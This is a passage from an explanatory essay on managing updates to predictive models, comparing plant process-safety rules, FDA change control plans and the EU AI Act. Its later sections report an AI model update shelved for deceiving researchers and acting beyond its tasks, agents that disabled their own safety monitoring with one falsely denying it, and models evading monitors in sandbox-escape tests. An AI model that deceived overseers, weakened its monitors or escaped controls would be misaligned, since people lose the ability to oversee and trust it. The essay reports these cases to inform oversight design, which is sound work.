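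Limits also block some good updates, as they did in the mineral thickener that Zong and colleagues studied. They are more useful if there is a fallback when the model reaches one. In a plant, the fallback is usually the ordinary feedback loops beneath the predictive controller, which engineers keep tuned. The AI Act's article on accuracy and robustness, published online by the European Commission as *Article 15*, mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make high-risk systems robust. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the Act's robustness requirement as resilience against disruptions to performance, and find legal shortcomings in these provisions. An AI system's previous version is the obvious fallback after a faulty update, but it doesn't protect against drift because it was fitted to older conditions. If conditions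 have changed, a simple rule or a person may be a better fallback, provided that staff still know how to do the work without the model.

### Reviewing changes before they take effect

The US process safety rule calls this habit management of change. Before any change to a hazardous process, the employer must consider the following:

1. The technical basis for the change.
2. Its effect on safety and health.
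3. Any changes it requires in the operating procedures.
4. How long it will take or last.
5. Who has to authorise it.

Workers whose jobs the change affects must be trained before the process restarts. The appendix counts new raw materials, a different catalyst, revised computer programs and altered alarms as changes. It also warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and it recommends a time limit because temporary changes tend to become permanent. A hospital that raises an alert threshold during an epidemic is making a temporary change.

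The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is one that meets the original design specification. This works for a pump, because its flow, pressure rating and materials cover nearly everything that matters about it. But if a model's specification required only a typical error below 0.01 on recent samples, the straight line refitted to y = x² between 0.9 and 1 would meet it and still be badly wrong at 0. A model's specification therefore has to cover the conditions the model may face later, as well as the current ones.

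The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a first final version in December 2024. The plan sets out the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing application. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

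The AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that the system must pass again after a "substantial modification", a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, changes from a system's continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

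| | US process safety rule | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Processes with large amounts of hazardous chemicals | Medical devices with AI software | High-risk AI systems |
| Reviewer | The employer | The FDA | The provider or an outside body |
| Time of review | Before each change | Once, for all planned changes | Before sale, and after each substantial modification |
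| Exempt changes | Replacements that meet the design specification | Changes that follow the plan | Changes that the first assessment covered |
| Checks when nothing has changed | Yearly, three-yearly and five-yearly | Manufacturer's quality system | Monitoring under the provider's plan |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Final guidance, not binding | Postponed for high-risk systems |

The July 2026 amendment postponed the EU's high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The postponement includes the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so the provisions on modifying and monitoring those systems have no practical effect yet.

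Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption favours old models that are left unchanged, which are the most likely to have drifted. A private hospital's risk model from 2027, for example, could stay exempt for as long as its design stays the same. Ordinary refits may not count as significant design changes, but a provider who is unsure might leave the model alone to keep the exemption.

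In all three regimes, a review starts when someone changes the system. But a model can also become wrong because its surroundings changed. The appendix to the US rule lists a new catalyst as a change, but not the slow decay of the old one. The rule deals with decay through its inspections, operating limits and fixed dates. For AI systems, the monitoring plan alone has to catch such changes, so the lack of detail about its contents is more serious.

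Many soft sensors will probably stay outside the AI Act. The amended definition of a safety component excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or quality control, unless their failure would endanger people. A purity estimate that helps a column run closer to its limit would usually be excluded, but a soft sensor that kept a reactor from a runaway reaction would not be.

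### Cases the rules leave open

CERRE describes several changes that are hard to classify under the Act. In one, an employer regularly retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications. This moving window, which plants also use to handle slow drift, may shift the model's accuracy between demographic groups. In another, the employer lowers the cut-off score for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code or data. CERRE suggests that providers can often settle such cases by describing the planned changes broadly in the first assessment. This gives providers a reason to include as many changes as possible, and the broader the description, the less of it an assessor can have tested.

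A further case involves four AI systems in a hospital, each from a different vendor. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and a ward system sets tighter alarms after surgery if that estimate is above 10%. Suppose the first system used to give elderly patients a risk of 14% when their true risk was 7%, and an update corrects the estimate. The ward system then relaxes its alarms for these patients, although nobody has tested it with relaxed alarms for them. The update may not count as a substantial modification of the first system, and nobody modified the ward system.

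Under product rules that the Act builds on, a manufacturer who modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. This saves a lot of work with a machine made of separate parts. It helps less with a neural network because training on one subject can change answers on another, so the developer often can't tell which old tests are still valid.

The Act could also discourage local repairs. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's obligations. A hospital can often correct a drifted risk model by re-estimating a single number, but it would have to be sure that the change didn't count as substantial.

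### An update stopped before release

A review before release stopped OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra update. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release the update in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human assistance. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems were not following instructions, trying to deceive researchers and acting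 beyond the assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026).

The expected improvement and the reported problems both concerned how the model worked on its own. A test that measured only how many tasks it finished might therefore have supported release. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so stopping meant a delay and lost work for the company. A plant engineer who rejects a new controller model is in much the same position.

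The case provides less evidence about the quality of such reviews. OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Employers under the US process safety rule also review their own changes, but the law sets out what they must consider and requires regular audits. They must also begin investigating within 48 hours any incident that could have led to a catastrophic release. One stopped model release can't show how many faulty versions have passed similar tests.

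### When the provider makes the change

A plant's vendor may write the control software, but the plant's engineers usually decide which model to install. Users of a general-purpose AI system often cannot choose, because the provider runs the model and can replace it. CERRE gives the example of a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, which greatly changes the tool's accuracy. The employer could review this change in advance only if the vendor announced it.

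Customers can regain some control by asking for contracts that guarantee a fixed version, notice before replacement, and a period in which both versions run side by side, much as plants compare a new soft sensor with laboratory values before using it for control. The amended AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. But the provider of a hiring tool will still find it hard to prove that a new underlying model is as good as the old one. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare a new version with.

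### Frozen versions or continual updating

Regulators and engineers disagree about whether an approved model should keep learning. One position is that each approval should apply to a single frozen version, and every new version should be reviewed. Reviewers then know exactly which model is in use and can reproduce a failure, and an unnoticed error in new data can't change the model. Review is also needed because a bad update is hard to recognise from recent results alone.

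The other position is that a frozen model drifts while it waits for approval, so it is safer to let it update within agreed limits. The FDA's predetermined change control plans and the AI Act's exception for learning systems both allow this. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes such plans as particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

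The earlier formula for refit intervals can show what waiting costs. If a review takes D days, the new model is already D days out of date when it enters service, and the average daily cost becomes

C/N + c·r²·(D² + D·N + N²/3)

With the same hypothetical plant as before, where a refit costs $10,000, and assuming that several versions can be under review at once, the results are:

| Review time | Cheapest interval between refits | Cost per day |
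|---|---|---|
| None | 42 days | $356 |
| 14 days | 36 days | $504 |
| 30 days | 31 days | $753 |
| 90 days | 22 days | $2,503 |

A three-month review makes drift about seven times as expensive, even if the review itself is free. If 2% of unreviewed updates went badly wrong and reviews caught all of them, a two-week review would pay for itself if each failure cost more than about $340,000, and a three-month review if each cost more than about $9 million. Thorough reviews therefore make sense for systems that could kill people, but are hard to justify for most purity estimates.

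Both positions assume that the data used for updates are sound, but the data often aren't when people adapt to the model. Suppose half of a company's applicants are qualified, and a certain phrase appears in the CVs of 60% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants. An applicant who uses the phrase then has a 75% chance of being qualified. Once career advisers learn that the hiring model rewards the phrase, 70% of qualified and 50% of unqualified applicants use it, and the chance falls to 58%. The model has caused concept drift. Retraining lowers the weight of the phrase, and applicants then look for another. By contrast, the rate at which a heat exchanger fouls depends on the oil and the flow, not on how the soft sensor works.

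A model can also become distorted by learning from its own results. If a high-risk system keeps learning after deployment, Article 15 of the AI Act requires its developers to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring model that learns only from the people it selected gets no data on how the rejected applicants would have done. Employers could interview a small random share of these applicants, which would serve the same purpose as a hospital's hold-out set and raise fewer ethical problems.

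The dispute narrows if different parts of a model follow different update rules. A plant can let the bias of a soft sensor move every day within a cap while freezing the slopes until an engineer has reviewed them. A hospital can do the same with the overall level of a risk model. During a three-month review, this correction would remove much of the loss shown in the table, as long as the drift was mostly a shift in y. The equivalent for a large language model is less clear. Providers can keep its facts current by updating the documents it searches while freezing its weights, but the updated documents can also change its behaviour.

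### Keeping safety shutdowns separate from the model

In a typical plant, the emergency shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves. It closes a valve when the pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever the soft sensor or predictive controller calculates. The US rule lists shutdown systems and controls as separate kinds of equipment and requires employers to test both.

A shutdown system protects a plant best when its failures are independent of the controller's. Suppose a controller lets the pressure rise too far once a year, and the shutdown system fails to respond one time in 100. If the two fail independently, an accident happens about once a century. But if 10% of the controller's failures come from a faulty pressure sensor that the shutdown system also uses, both fail together in those cases, and an accident happens about every nine years.

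Simple limits of this kind also work for AI systems. An ordinary program can block payments above a set amount, cut off network access or stop an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) after a fixed time. These limits work without interpreting what the agent is doing, so they don't lose accuracy when the model changes. But many possible harms have no equivalent of a pressure limit. For example, no fixed threshold separates a useful software change from one that hides a security hole. Developers therefore use other AI models to monitor agents, and those monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents.

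Unlike a heat exchanger, an AI agent can also interfere with its monitor. ABC News reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that OpenAI had described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this could be a "benign" excess of persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Two cases are too few to show how common this behaviour is.

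People in plants also switch off alarms that get in their way, which is one reason the appendix to the US rule counts changes to alarms and interlocks (automatic safety cut-outs) as changes that need authorisation. Under the same principle, an agent would have no technical means of altering its monitor, and a person outside the task would have to approve any change. This would have prevented both cases if the agents had no other route to the monitoring system. It wouldn't help against an agent that leaves the monitor running and acts in ways it doesn't detect.

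The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in December 2026 that monitoring AI systems is getting harder (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). Recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which monitors could otherwise read. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute instructed models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, this test shows what they can do but not how often they would try it unprompted. The institute adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

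In plant terms, the monitor is a model whose inputs are an agent's actions and reasoning and whose target is whether the agent is doing something harmful. When a new agent writes down less of its reasoning, the same record no longer indicates the same risk, so the monitor faces concept drift even though it has not changed. A plant would detect this drift with laboratory samples, and the closest equivalent for a monitor is a staged test, in which researchers have an agent attempt something forbidden and count how often the monitor detects it. If a monitor caught 90 of 100 staged attempts by the old agent but catches only 70 of 100 by the new one, the difference is too large to be chance, and the developer knows the monitor needs work before the new agent is deployed.
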